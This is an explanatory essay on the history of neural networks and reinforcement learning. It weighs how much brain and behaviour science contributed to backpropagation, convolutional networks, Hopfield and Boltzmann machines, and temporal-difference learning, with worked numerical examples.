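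To train the machine, the operator read the error e (the desired output minus the actual sum) from a meter and changed each gain by e/17, upwards if its input was +1 and downwards if it was −1. If the error was 3.4, each gain moved by 0.2, and the seventeen changes together removed the error. Adjusting the gains for the next pattern slightly undid this correction, but over many patterns the errors became small. In one experiment, the machine learned to give a different meter reading for each of the letters T, G and F.

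The general form of the rule is Δwᵢ = ηexᵢ. This is gradient descent on the squared error, because the slope of ½e² with respect to wᵢ is −exᵢ. Widrow and Hoff took their approach from Norbert Wiener's theory of filters, which separate signals from noise, and from search methods that numerical analysts had devised. They called their element a neuron because it somewhat resembled a model of von Neumann's. The neurophysiologist David Hubel later pointed out to Widrow that this wasn't a good name, since the Adaline also contained the synapses and a mechanism for training them.

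Widrow and Lehr's history of the field, *30 Years of Adaptive Neural Networks* (1990), describes the perceptron rule and the Widrow–Hoff rule as independent developments. So engineers would probably have had a trainable weighted sum by about 1960 even if no psychologist had worked on one. The name "neuron" traces back to McCulloch and Pitts, whose paper von Neumann had cited, but the learning rule does not.

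Both machines were limited because a single unit can't compute "one or the other but not both" (XOR). Such a unit fires when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero. To compute XOR, it must fire for either input alone, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive, and so must their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b. It must not fire with no input, so b must be zero or negative. But then w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large as that sum, so the unit also fires when both inputs are on. An extra layer of units solves the problem, but nobody had a good way to train one. Rosenblatt had left the connections into his middle layer random and fixed. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set out the limitations in a 1969 book, which led to a break in funding, according to the Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024).

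### Backpropagation in one small network

The units in a middle or "hidden" layer are hard to train because the training data doesn't include correct values for them. Backpropagation calculates how much each unit contributed to the final error. Suppose a network has one input x, one hidden unit h = w₁x and an output y = w₂h, so y = w₂w₁x. If x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, then h = 2 and y = 6. If the target t is 5, the loss L = ½(y − t)² is 0.5.

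The backward pass starts at the output and applies the chain rule one step at a time:

| Slope | How to get it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| ∂L/∂y | y − t | 1 |
| ∂L/∂w₂ | ∂L/∂y × h | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| ∂L/∂h | ∂L/∂y × w₂ | 1 × 3 = 3 |
| ∂L/∂w₁ | ∂L/∂h × x | 3 × 1 = 3 |

With a step size of 0.05, w₂ falls from 3 to 2.9 and w₁ from 2 to 1.85. The output becomes 5.365, and the loss drops from 0.5 to about 0.07. The third row matters most for a deep network because once we know the slope for the hidden unit, we can compute the slopes for everything that feeds into it without starting again from the output. This is why one backward pass is enough to find every slope.

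### Who found it

Widrow and Lehr point out that the idea of sending errors backwards through a nonlinear system had existed for centuries in the calculus of variations, and that engineers in optimal control had used such methods widely since the 1960s. In 1960 Henry Kelley published a gradient method for finding the best flight paths, and in 1961 Arthur Bryson published a related method for processes with many stages. An aircraft's state at each stage depends on its previous state and a control setting, so sₖ₊₁ = f(sₖ, uₖ). To improve the settings, an engineer starts with the final error and works backwards, using λₖ = λₖ₊₁ × ∂f/∂sₖ to find how much the state at each stage affected that error. If the stages are layers and the control settings are weights, this is backpropagation. In the small network above, λ is 1 at the output and 3 at the hidden unit.

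In 1970 Seppo Linnainmaa, then a master's student in Helsinki, found a general version of backpropagation while studying how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. His method works for any calculation made of simple steps, and finds the slope of the result with respect to every input in one backward sweep. The sweep takes only a few times as long as the calculation. Software that trains neural networks now applies this method automatically.

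Paul Werbos developed backpropagation for neural networks in 1971 and published it in his 1974 doctoral thesis, which hardly anybody noticed. David Parker rediscovered it in 1982 and published a report in 1985. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams also rediscovered it, and their 1986 paper made it famous. The Nobel Committee for Physics writes that the three "reinvented" it, and considers it more important that they showed networks with hidden layers learning tasks that networks without hidden layers cannot learn.

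So many independent discoveries are good evidence that backpropagation would have arrived without any one of these people. It isn't clear that anyone borrowed it from control theory, since the 1986 team seem to have worked it out themselves, but they needed nothing from neuroscience. They even had to give up the most biological feature of the 1943 model, units that are either on or off. The output of such a unit has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, where the slope is undefined, so the chain rule gives no useful gradient for training earlier layers. Backpropagation needed smooth units, while Widrow's group had been using hard thresholds when they tried and failed to train several layers in the 1960s.

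### Learning from a few examples at a time

Augustin-Louis Cauchy described gradient descent in 1847. Computing the exact slope over a large collection of examples is slow, so in practice developers estimate it from a small random batch, take a step and draw another batch. The theory behind this method, called stochastic gradient descent, comes from statistics. In 1951 Herbert Robbins and Sutton Monro considered how to find the setting θ at which some quantity averages zero when every measurement Y of it is noisy. They proposed the update θₙ₊₁ = θₙ − aₙYₙ, with step sizes aₙ that shrink over time.

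The steps must add up to infinity, or the search might stop before it reaches its target, but their squares must have a finite sum so that the noise eventually dies away. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on meet both conditions. If Y is the slope of the loss on a randomly chosen example, the procedure is stochastic gradient descent. Widrow and Hoff, whose method also learned from one pattern at a time, described the same trade-off between the speed of adaptation and the precision of the adjustments.

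### What physics added, and what is left of it

In 1982 the physicist John Hopfield published a network that works as a memory. Every unit connects to every other with the same weight in both directions, and each is either on (+1) or off (−1, though Hopfield wrote 0). The network has an energy, E = −½ΣJᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ, where Jᵢⱼ is the weight between units i and j and sᵢ is the state of unit i. Physicists use the same formula for a magnet made of many small interacting magnets. When a unit switches to match the sign of its total input, the energy never rises, so the network settles into a low point. Hopfield used Hebb's rule to set the weights so that the memories are low points.

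Suppose a network of three units stores the pattern (+1, +1, −1). Hebb's rule sets the weight between two units to the product of their states, so J₁₂ = 1, J₁₃ = −1 and J₂₃ = −1. If the network starts with the second unit wrong, at (+1, −1, −1), its energy is +1. The second unit receives 1 × 1 from the first and −1 × −1 from the third, a total of 2, so it switches to +1. This restores the pattern and lowers the energy to −3. Hopfield estimated that a network of N units can store roughly 0.15N patterns before they interfere with each other.

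Hinton, Terrence Sejnowski and others extended the Hopfield network into the Boltzmann machine between 1983 and 1985. They added hidden units and made all the units noisy, so that the probability of each network state is proportional to e^(−E/T), a formula from statistical physics in which E is the state's energy and T is the temperature. Training compares how often two units are on together when the network is given real data with how often this happens when it runs freely, and raises or lowers the weight between them in proportion to the difference. Each connection needs only local information, but large networks take far too long to settle. Hinton later removed the connections among hidden units, which made training much faster, and stacked these "restricted" machines to give deep networks good initial weights before training with backpropagation.

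The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences awarded the 2024 physics prize to Hopfield for the associative memory and to Hinton for a method that finds properties in data by itself (*The Nobel Prize in Physics 2024*, 2024). Neither is part of present language models. In his Nobel lecture, *Boltzmann Machines* (2024), Hinton said that researchers stopped using restricted Boltzmann machines once they had found other ways to set the starting weights. He called them "historical enzymes" because they had helped to bring about a change and were then no longer needed. Stacks of these machines had gone into Google's speech recognition in 2012 and had helped to convince people that deep networks could work.

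Bialek, a physicist who admires Hopfield's work, agrees that large language models are "very far from" both designs. He thinks we might have had ChatGPT without them, although they were part of the history that led to it. Language models do share one formula with the Boltzmann machine. They turn scores into probabilities with an expression of the same form as e^(−E/T), and developers call the adjustable T "temperature". But statisticians were already using that form for regression, so its use in language models probably didn't depend on the Boltzmann machine. Researchers later found a mathematical connection between newer Hopfield networks and the transformer, but this is at most a later resemblance.

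Physics therefore contributed less to the mechanisms of current AI than the prize might suggest. Its contribution also overlaps with that of brain science, because Hopfield was trying to explain how large groups of neurons compute and used a psychologist's learning rule.

### Why real neurons probably don't learn this way

In the third row of the small network's table, the backward pass found the slope for the hidden unit by multiplying by 3, the value of w₂. Synapses in the brain mostly carry signals one way, so a neuron that sends signals through w₂ would have no obvious access to that weight. A separate return path would need a matching copy of every forward weight. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.

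Hinton also considers backpropagation rather implausible as a theory of the brain, and notes that the two passes carry different kinds of quantity, with activities going forward and sensitivities going back. *The brain as a blueprint* adds that the method needs exact slopes, that each layer's error signal depends on the whole network's output, and that training is separate from use, unlike in animals. *Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (Macpherson, Churchland and colleagues, 2021) finds little evidence that backpropagation changes the connections between real neurons, although some recent theories propose that the brain does something close to it.

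Feedback alignment makes those theories more plausible. In this method, the error travels back through fixed random weights instead of copies of the forward ones. The forward weights gradually adjust until this gives a useful direction, and networks can learn surprisingly well, so they may not need perfect copies. But even if neuroscientists found such a mechanism in the cortex, they would be finding the resemblance after backpropagation had been developed. Backpropagation is still the standard way to train artificial networks.

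Boltzmann machines are an awkward case for anyone who wants to choose algorithms by how brain-like they are. Their local learning rule looked more biological than backpropagation, and Hinton recalls that he and Sejnowski were completely convinced it was how the brain works and expected a Nobel Prize in physiology or medicine for it. But the rule turned out to be too slow, and backpropagation took over.

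### The psychologists who kept going

A better argument for brain and behaviour science is based on who kept working on neural networks. *How psychologists kick-started AI by studying the human mind* (Ludlow and Zarnegar, 2025) traces a line of psychologists from Hebb and Rosenblatt to Rumelhart, and notes that Hinton has a degree in psychology. It also says that the Nobel committee highlighted the crucial role of psychologists. That is an overstatement, because the committee's document calls only Hebb a psychologist and describes its theme as how physics had driven the field.

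A researcher's training does not always show where their methods came from. Rosenblatt trained in psychology, and the perceptron's wiring and learning rules follow theories of the brain. Rumelhart and Hinton also studied psychology, but backpropagation uses the chain rule from calculus, and the Boltzmann machine's mathematics came from physics.

But the list is better evidence about who kept working on neural networks. Through the 1970s most AI researchers wrote programs that followed logical rules. Widrow's group at Stanford gave up on networks with several adaptive layers and spent about twenty years on signal processing, where the group's learning rule proved useful in modems and for removing echoes from telephone lines. In the early 1980s Rumelhart and another psychologist, James McClelland, led the parallel distributed processing group, which argued that the mind stores knowledge in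 the connections among many simple units. The group's 1986 books, which included a chapter explaining backpropagation, were popular well beyond psychology.

The neglect of Werbos's 1974 thesis is probably the best evidence that the psychologists' involvement mattered. The thesis described a usable method for training hidden layers, but for more than a decade it changed almost nothing. Widrow and Lehr credit the method's eventual success largely to the clear framework in which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented it. People who wanted to know how a mind could form its own concepts also had a reason to care what hidden units learned, while someone calculating rounding errors had none. Computers had become much faster by 1986, however, so the psychologists' involvement doesn't explain the whole difference.

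Their field as a whole did not support them either. Macpherson and colleagues describe resistance to neural networks in both AI and cognitive science until at least the 1990s. Other people also kept working on neural networks, including the engineers Kunihiko Fukushima and Teuvo Kohonen and several physicists in the 1970s. Parker had published backpropagation a year before the famous paper, so another group might have popularised it within a few years.

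A minority of psychologists and cognitive scientists probably brought the revival forward by some years. They supplied little of the mathematics, but they made a substantial contribution by insisting that networks should learn their own internal representations. This idea came from their conviction about what kind of system a mind is, and it didn't require them to be right about how neurons learn.

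## Convolutional networks and the visual cortex

Backpropagation adjusts the weights in a network, but the designer still has to decide which units connect to which. For networks that recognise images, Hubel and Wiesel's recordings from the brains of cats suggested one of the first good answers. Zador and colleagues rely on this example, writing that Hubel and Wiesel's work inspired the convolutional networks that set off the recent boom in AI. It is probably the best example of a specific finding about the brain being used in a working AI system. But a convolutional network combines two ideas, and the evidence for a biological origin is much better for one than for the other.

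### Simple and complex cells

For *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex* (1959), Hubel and Wiesel recorded from single cells in the visual cortex of 24 anaesthetised cats while shining small spots of light into the animals' eyes. They found several hundred cells and studied 45 of them for two to nine hours each. Most cells responded to light only in one small region of the retina, called the cell's receptive field. Light in some parts of the field made the cell fire more, and light in other parts made it fire less.

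In the retina, the excitatory and inhibitory parts of a cell's receptive field form a disc inside a ring, but in the cortex they lie side by side, often as long strips. A spot of light that covered the whole field usually had no effect, because the effects of the two kinds of strip cancelled out. A narrow bar of light along an excitatory strip made the cell fire strongly. One cell responded vigorously to a vertical bar and not at all to a horizontal one.

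Hubel and Wiesel (1962), in *Receptive Fields, Binocular Interaction and Functional Architecture in the Cat's Visual Cortex*, sorted 303 cells into two kinds. The 233 simple cells needed a bar at the right angle in the right place. The 70 complex cells also needed the right angle, but responded to a bar anywhere in a wider area. Hubel and Wiesel tentatively suggested that a complex cell takes its input from several simple cells that prefer the same angle at slightly different positions. A bar anywhere in the wider area would then excite at least one of these simple cells, which would help to excite the complex cell. They also speculated that another stage built in the same way could recognise a shape regardless of its position, so the brain would not need thousands of cells for each shape, one for every position.

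### The neocognitron

Kunihiko Fukushima, an electrical engineer at the Japanese broadcaster NHK, turned this scheme into a computer program. He had worked since 1965 with a team of engineers and biologists on how the brain processes pictures and sounds. He told Asian Scientist that his interest in the brain came before his interest in machine learning (*The Maverick Who Gave Machines The Gift Of Sight*, 2021).

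*Neocognitron* (Fukushima, 1980) describes a network with alternating layers of S-cells and C-cells, which correspond to simple and complex cells. Each S-cell detects one feature at one position. The S-cells that detect the same feature at different positions form a plane, and the first S-layer has 24 planes. A C-cell responds strongly if at least one S-cell in a small patch of a plane does. To recognise a letter A, the first S-layer might detect the peak at the top and the two places where the crossbar meets the sides. An S-cell in the next S-layer responds only if these features appear in roughly the right arrangement, and the C-cells in between allow each feature to be slightly out of place. After three pairs of layers, each C-cell covers the whole image.

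The network learns without labels. When a pattern appears, the learning rule selects the most active S-cell in a plane and strengthens its connections from active inputs, much as Hebb had proposed. It then applies the same change to every other S-cell in that plane. Fukushima presented the digits 0 to 4 twenty times each, and by the end each digit had its own output cell, which still responded when the digit was shifted, slightly distorted or noisy. The network could learn all ten digits only if it was carefully tuned and the digits were presented in a skilfully chosen way.

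Fukushima borrowed the alternating layers from Hubel and Wiesel's model of the visual cortex. He names it as his source, and the details match. The model didn't have to be right about the brain for this to work. Fukushima knew that some complex cells receive signals that bypass the simple cells, but he kept the scheme as a description of the main flow of information. The later stages of his network went beyond what Hubel and Wiesel had found, although recordings from monkeys had suggested that some cells respond to whole shapes, such as the outline of a hand.

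### From speech to zip codes

Fukushima suggested that the same principle could work for speech. In 1987 Alex Waibel and colleagues, working in Japan, built a time-delay network to tell apart spoken consonants such as b, d and g. It applied the same weights to successive short stretches of a recording, because a "b" is still a "b" if it starts a few hundredths of a second later. They trained these shared weights by backpropagation, which only requires adding up the slopes from every place where the network uses a weight.

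*Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network* (Le Cun, Boser and colleagues, 1989) describes a network trained at AT&T's Bell Laboratories to recognise images of digits. The data were 9,298 handwritten digits from zip codes on mail that passed through the Buffalo post office, along with 3,349 printed digits. The network's first layer slides a five-by-five window over the image and applies the same weights at every position, which gives a "feature map" of where some local pattern occurs. The next layer averages each block of four neighbouring units, halving the resolution in both directions. Another pair of such layers follows, and then ten output units, one for each digit.

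The averaging step, now called pooling, does the same job as Fukushima's C-cells. It makes the network less sensitive to small shifts in a feature's position, which is acceptable because the later layers need only a rough location. Many later networks take the largest value in each block instead of the average. If four units have the values 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 0, averaging gives 0.25 and taking the maximum gives 0.9. HMAX, a prominent model of the visual cortex, also used the maximum (Lindsay, 2020, *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System*).

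Training took three days on a workstation. The network misread 3.4% of the test digits. After rejecting the 9% of handwritten digits it classified with the least confidence, it misread 1% of the rest.

Le Cun and colleagues call their design "reminiscent" of the neocognitron, but credit weight sharing to a 1986 chapter by Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams. They cite no physiology. They argue from geometry that a detector useful in one part of an image will probably be useful in others. *Backpropagation Applied to Handwritten Zip Code Recognition* (1989), another paper from the group, likewise presents the design as a way to build constraints from the task into the network. Physiology still influenced the network through Fukushima, but the 1989 reasoning about shared weights doesn't depend on it.

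### Two ideas in one operation

A convolutional layer computes each unit of a feature map as

y(i, j) = f(Σ w(a, b) x(i + a, j + b) + c),

where x is the image, i and j give the unit's position in the map, and a and b run over the small window. The unit receives input only from pixels inside its window, which makes its field local. The weights w depend on a and b but not on i and j, so every unit in the map uses the same ones. A designer could adopt local fields without shared weights.

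The two ideas save very different numbers of weights. In Le Cun and colleagues' first layer, the image is 28 pixels wide (including a blank border), and a five-pixel window fits into 28 pixels at 24 positions, so the map is 24 by 24. Leaving out the offset c, the options are:

| How the map connects to the image | Calculation | Weights to learn |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit to every pixel | 784 × 576 | 451,584 |
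| Each unit to its own 5×5 window | 576 × 25 | 14,400 |
| The same 25 weights in every window | 25 | 25 |

Local fields reduce the count of adjustable numbers about 31-fold, and sharing reduces it another 576-fold. Sharing reduces how much the network has to learn from its examples, though the computer still has to do 14,400 multiplications for the map. The complete network had 98,442 connections but only 2,578 adjustable numbers. Le Cun and colleagues thought that a fully connected network powerful enough for the task would have far too many adjustable numbers to work well on new digits.

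Local fields closely match the biology, but the cat recordings are not their only possible source. LeCun and Bengio's *Convolutional Networks for Images, Speech, and Time-Series* traces them to Rosenblatt's perceptron, which appeared at almost the same time as Hubel and Wiesel's discovery. Either way, the idea came from brain and behaviour science. Engineers would probably have found local fields anyway, since neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object.

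### Whether the cortex shares weights

Gershman accepts that the visual cortex inspired convolutional networks, but argues that the networks contradicted the biological data from the beginning. If the cells in a layer share weights, their receptive fields must be copies of one another at different positions. The fields that Hubel and Wiesel mapped in 1959 varied in total width from about 4° to 10°. Some had a narrow centre with broad flanks, others had a large centre with narrow flanks, and in many the two flanks differed in size and shape. The cells also differed in which eye could drive them and in how they responded to movement. In 1974 Hubel and Wiesel reported that fields get larger with distance from the centre of gaze. Gershman concludes that weight sharing was the least biological assumption in the design, but was of great practical value because it removed so many weights.

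The variety among these cells is weak evidence against sharing, because a convolutional layer also contains many different detectors, each copied across the image. An experimenter who sampled 45 S-cells from the 24 planes of Fukushima's first layer would find plenty of variety too. Refuting sharing would require evidence that cells with matching fields don't recur at other positions, which 45 cells from 24 cats can't provide. The field widths are also uncertain, since Hubel and Wiesel warned that the outer borders were often hard to find and that a field's measured size might depend on the stimulus.

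Hubel and Wiesel's own theory also requires something like copies, because a complex cell can ignore a bar's exact position only if it receives input from simple cells that prefer the same angle and have similar fields at staggered positions. They wrote in 1962 that the cortex represents each small region of the visual field "over and over again in column after column", for one angle and then another. Ott, Linstead and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in the Machine*, therefore trace weight sharing to Hubel and Wiesel, whose work they took to suggest that whole arrays of neurons carry out the same simple operation at every location.

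This reply makes approximate copying plausible, at least between neighbouring positions, but it doesn't justify exact sharing across the whole image. Fields grow systematically larger away from the centre of gaze, and a variety of detectors can't explain that. Gershman points out that Fukushima did not cite the 1974 paper. But the 1962 paper, which Fukushima did cite, already reports that fields are smaller near the centre, so the conflict was visible from the start.

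Exact sharing also needs a mechanism to keep synapses in different places identical while learning changes them, which Ott and colleagues consider extremely implausible in any physical system. Fukushima admitted that nobody knew whether real synapses behaved this way, and called it a hypothesis. The evidence offered for it came from a different part of the brain in different animals. If surgeons remove half of a fish's optic tectum, a region that receives signals from the eye, the whole retina reconnects to the remaining half in an orderly, compressed map. Fukushima told Asian Scientist that this regrowth had inspired the method for keeping connections shared. But the regrowth is evidence about where connections go and doesn't establish that their strengths match, so it is only loose inspiration.

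Ott and colleagues tested a network with local fields in which every position learns its own weights. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, an ordinary convolutional network was right about 70% of the time and the network with unshared weights about 68%. When they trained the unshared network on millions of shifted copies of the pictures, it reached 77%. They didn't train the convolutional network on shifted copies, so the 77% doesn't prove that unshared weights are better. They also report, without giving figures, that units trained on shifted pictures ended up with roughly the same weights. An animal's eyes constantly move over the world, so a brain might get approximate weight sharing from experience, without a special mechanism.

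Their experiment also shows a limit of exact weight sharing. A convolutional network they trained on centred handwritten digits got 99% of similar test digits right but only 65% of shifted ones. When the image shifts, the feature map shifts with it, but later layers that connect to the whole map can still depend on where the features are.

Neuroscience supplied local receptive fields and the alternation of detecting and pooling, while exact weight sharing was mostly an engineering simplification. Weight sharing would very probably have arrived without the cat experiments, because the speech researchers had their own reason for it and engineers were already applying one filter at every point of a signal.

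Designers built local fields and pooling into these networks, so finding them in both the networks and the brain is not evidence of convergence. Lindsay argues that a fair test needs similarities that nobody designed. A 2014 study found one, after researchers recorded brain cell activity in monkeys looking at pictures of objects. Networks that were better at recognising objects also predicted the cells' activity better. But Gershman argues that recent models predict activity in the early visual areas only slightly better than an untrained network does. If he is right, much of the match in those areas comes from the design and little from what the network learned.

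### ImageNet, WordNet and graphics processors

Bell Laboratories developed its network into a system that read cheques, but most vision researchers preferred other methods until 2012. That year Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton, at the University of Toronto, entered an eight-layer convolutional network called AlexNet in the ImageNet challenge, a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Given five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

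AlexNet's main parts were already in the 1989 design, but its scale was much larger. It had about 60 million adjustable numbers, over 20,000 times as many as Le Cun and colleagues' network, and learned from more than a million photographs instead of about 10,000 digits. Training took five to six days on two graphics processors, chips that engineers had developed to draw video games. These chips suited convolution because, like drawing a scene, it requires doing the same arithmetic for many pixels at once.

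The photographs came from ImageNet, a collection that the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and colleagues presented in 2009. They took its categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, where a beagle is a kind of hound and a hound is a kind of dog. The psychologist George Miller and colleagues had started WordNet at Princeton in the 1980s, drawing on theories of how people store the meanings of words. Li's team searched the web for pictures of each category and paid online workers to check them. The team therefore borrowed part of the problem, the list of things to recognise, from psychologists. This saved a lot of work, but a list from another source could probably have served, and nothing in AlexNet's design came from WordNet.

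Zador and colleagues suggest that convolutional networks might have come into use decades after Hubel and Wiesel's discovery because neuroscience focused on human health, which left few people trained in both neuroscience and AI. This may explain some of the delay before 1980, but not the 23 years after 1989, when engineers had a working network but lacked the data and computing power to make it much larger.

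After 2012, designers tried deeper networks, different numbers of feature maps and connections that skip layers. They wanted better scores on standard tests, and sometimes smaller networks. Lindsay writes that resemblance to biology was "not a driving factor".

### Vision transformers

In 2020 researchers at Google showed that a network could recognise images with little of this structure. Their vision transformer cuts an image into squares, typically 16 by 16 pixels. It turns each square into a list of numbers, adds a learned code for its position, and processes the lists as a language model processes words. Attention can combine information from all the squares, even in the first layer, so the network has to learn from examples that nearby squares are usually more relevant.

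Learning this takes a lot of data. When the researchers trained the vision transformer only on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs, it did somewhat worse than convolutional networks of similar size. When they pretrained it on about 300 million images, it did as well or better. With less data, the convolutional networks' built-in structure had made up for the missing examples, as it had in Ott and colleagues' much smaller experiment.

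Vision transformers gave up most of the locality, the idea that follows the visual cortex most closely, and it turned out to be dispensable when there was enough data. They kept weight sharing, which the biology supports least. They use the same weights to convert every square of the image into numbers, and each later layer also applies one set of weights at all positions.

Convolutional networks are still widely used. In 2022 researchers at Meta and Berkeley updated one with training methods and design choices from transformers, and it performed about as well as vision transformers of similar size, so attention was probably not the only reason transformers had been ahead. Most large models that handle both text and images now process the images with transformers. Convolutional networks remain common in medical imaging and on phones and cameras, where data or computing power is limited. In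 2025 Meta trained DINOv3, a vision transformer with about seven billion weights, then used it to train a set of much smaller convolutional networks for devices that could not run the original.

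## Reinforcement learning and the study of animal learning

While convolutional networks link AI to recordings from single brain cells, reinforcement learning links it to psychologists who studied the behavior of whole animals, mostly without examining their brains. Hassabis and colleagues call neuroscience "instrumental" in the rise of reinforcement learning, and describe the field's best-known method, temporal-difference (TD) learning, as "inextricably intertwined" with research on animals. Gershman thinks animals inspired TD learning only "in a fairly weak sense". Much of the reinforcement learning now applied to language models no longer uses TD learning.

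Before the 1980s, three groups worked on parts of what became reinforcement learning, with little contact with one another: psychologists who trained animals, mathematicians and engineers who controlled machines, and programmers who wanted computers to play games.

### From the law of effect to prediction errors

In the 1890s the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes with food outside. A cat clawed and bit at everything until it happened to pull the right loop or press the right bar. Over repeated trials, escape times fell, for example from 300 seconds to six or seven. The 1911 version of his law of effect holds that a response followed by satisfaction becomes more likely in the same situation, and one followed by discomfort becomes less likely. In 1948 Alan Turing sketched a machine that would learn in a similar way from "pleasure" and "pain" signals, and a few years later Claude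 Shannon built a mechanical mouse that learned a maze by trial and error.

Most AI researchers then lost track of the idea without noticing. Barto (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning*, blames confusion over the word "error". Widrow and Hoff wrote about trial and error, but their machine learned by error correction, which requires somebody to supply the right answer. A reward only indicates how good the learner's answer was, so the learner has to try alternatives and compare the results.

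Ivan Pavlov's dogs learned something else, that a signal predicts food whatever the animal does. By the end of the 1960s psychologists knew that repeated pairing was not enough for this. If an animal has already learned that a tone predicts food, and the experimenter adds a light to the tone, the animal learns almost nothing about the light. Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner explained this effect, called blocking, with a formula in 1972:

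ΔV(A) = αβ(R − V(total)).

V(A) is the strength of the association between cue A and the food, V(total) is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present, R is the strength that this amount of food can support, and α and β set the speed of learning. The animal learns only when the outcome differs from what it expected. If R is 1 and the tone already has a strength of 1, the error, R − V(total), is zero and the light gains nothing. If the tone were untrained and αβ were 0.1, the light would gain 0.1 on the first trial.

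This is essentially the Widrow–Hoff rule from twelve years earlier, although the psychologists needed it to explain a puzzle about animals. By 1975, both fields had a rule for learning from prediction errors.

### What the TD error adds

The Rescorla–Wagner rule treats a whole trial as one event, so it ignores the order and timing of cues within the trial. It also can't explain second-order conditioning. Once a tone predicts food, an experimenter can train the animal to respond to a light by pairing the light with the tone, without any food, because the tone has become something like a reward.

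TD learning handles both by updating at every moment. Let V(s) be the learner's estimate of the future reward it can expect from situation s. When the learner moves from s to s′ and receives reward r, the TD error is

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The learner then adds αδ to V(s), where α is the step size.

Suppose a step brings no reward (r = 0) but takes the learner from a situation it values at 0.5 to one it values at 1. With γ = 0.9, the error is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.5 = 0.4. With a step size of 0.1, V(s) rises to 0.54. A rule that compared V(s) only with the immediate reward would find an error of −0.5 and lower the estimate to 0.45, even though the learner's prospects had improved. The term γV(s′) lets the learner raise its estimate when its prospects improve, before any reward arrives. But because it corrects one guess using another,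 a mistake in V(s′) spreads to V(s).

As a theory of animal learning, the TD model predicted that if an animal has fully learned one cue and a second cue is added that starts earlier, the new cue will take over while the old one weakens. This was surprising because blocking should keep the animal from learning about the new cue. Nobody had reported the effect when Sutton and Barto introduced the model. In 1987 James Kehoe and colleagues confirmed it in rabbits by measuring the movement of a membrane that protects the eye.

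### Bellman's equation and Samuel's checkers program

In the 1950s the mathematician Richard Bellman studied how to make a sequence of decisions when each one affects the choices available later. His central equation says that the value of a situation under the best possible decisions is

V(s) = max [r + γ × expected V(s′)],

where the maximum is over the available actions. Dynamic programming, Bellman's method, starts at the last stage and works backwards, much as the flight-path calculations that anticipated backpropagation did. In its usual form, it needs the probability of every possible move from one situation to another, and it sweeps through every situation. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions. Barto and colleagues worked out that a single sweep would take more than a thousand years on the fastest computers of the early 1990s.

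The TD update nudges V(s) towards the right-hand side of an equation like Bellman's, but uses the one move that happened instead of an average over all possible moves. After many passes forward through experience, information about the ending spreads back to the start. Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon combined this method with a neural network trained by backpropagation. After a million or more games against itself, it played nearly as well as the best humans, without needing to visit most of the game's 10²⁰ positions.

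Arthur Samuel had used a similar method for checkers in 1959. His program scored a board by adding weighted features, looked several moves ahead, and adjusted its weights to bring the current board's score closer to that of the board its search predicted. Samuel apparently got the idea of an adjustable scoring function from Shannon's proposals for computer chess, and he did not refer to any research on animals. Samuel and Bellman had both arrived at the same basic operation, but Barto found no sign that they knew of each other's work.

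Other researchers separately developed TD learning or similar methods. Ian Witten published the simplest TD rule in 1977, as part of a controller for the kind of decision problem that Bellman had defined. John Holland, who designed programs that evolve, devised a closely related way of passing credit back along a chain of rules. Given so many separate discoveries, AI researchers would very probably have had something like TD learning by the end of the 1980s even if nobody had studied animal learning.

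### Gershman's argument from dates

Gershman asks whether data on animals directly inspired the TD algorithm, and compares a 1981 paper and a 1990 chapter by Sutton and Barto. Both model conditioning and use largely the same experiments, but only the chapter uses the TD algorithm. Gershman argues that if the data had been a powerful source of inspiration, Sutton and Barto should have found the algorithm in 1981. They instead spent the years in between working out what problem a reward-driven learner has to solve. Their solution to that engineering problem then gave them a better model of animals.

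Sutton and Barto say that theories of animal learning strongly influenced their early work on temporal-difference (TD) learning, and that they recognised the connection to Samuel's work only afterwards. Sutton wrote about learning from changes in successive predictions as early as 1978, and he and Barto count their 1981 model as a case of TD learning.

The 1981 rule was close to the later one. It learned from the change in a signal that added the reward to the prediction, roughly [r′ + V(s′)] − [r + V(s)], where r and r′ are the rewards at the two moments. Because it subtracted the earlier reward, the end of a reward acted as a punishment, which gave wrong predictions about animals. By 1983 Sutton and Barto had fixed this and added the discount γ, so the gap was about two years, not nine. But they made the change in a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart, as we would expect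 from Gershman's account.

A delay between a finding and a later idea is only weak evidence that the finding didn't inspire the idea. Researchers can use data to identify a problem and rule out bad answers long before anyone finds a good one. For example, Fukushima published the neocognitron 18 years after Hubel and Wiesel described complex cells, and their influence on it is widely accepted.

Besides encouraging Sutton and Barto, psychologists gave them a specific idea. They had long held that a cue that predicts reward comes to act as a reward, and the term γV(s′) expresses that principle mathematically. TD learning is therefore partly borrowed from psychology, although psychologists had stated the mechanism mostly in words. The proofs that TD learning converges and the explanation of why it works came from mathematics. "A fairly weak sense" seems to understate psychology's contribution,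 but Gershman is right that physiology contributed very little to the algorithm.

Physiology did help start the work. Harry Klopf, a physiologist employed by the US Air Force, proposed that every neuron is hedonistic, adjusting its connections to get more of one kind of input and less of another. Barto joined a project at the University of Massachusetts to find out whether this idea had merit. Sutton told Communications of the ACM that Klopf had brought him and Barto together, and that Klopf had seen that machine learning "had become pattern recognition" and had lost the idea of agents that could learn.

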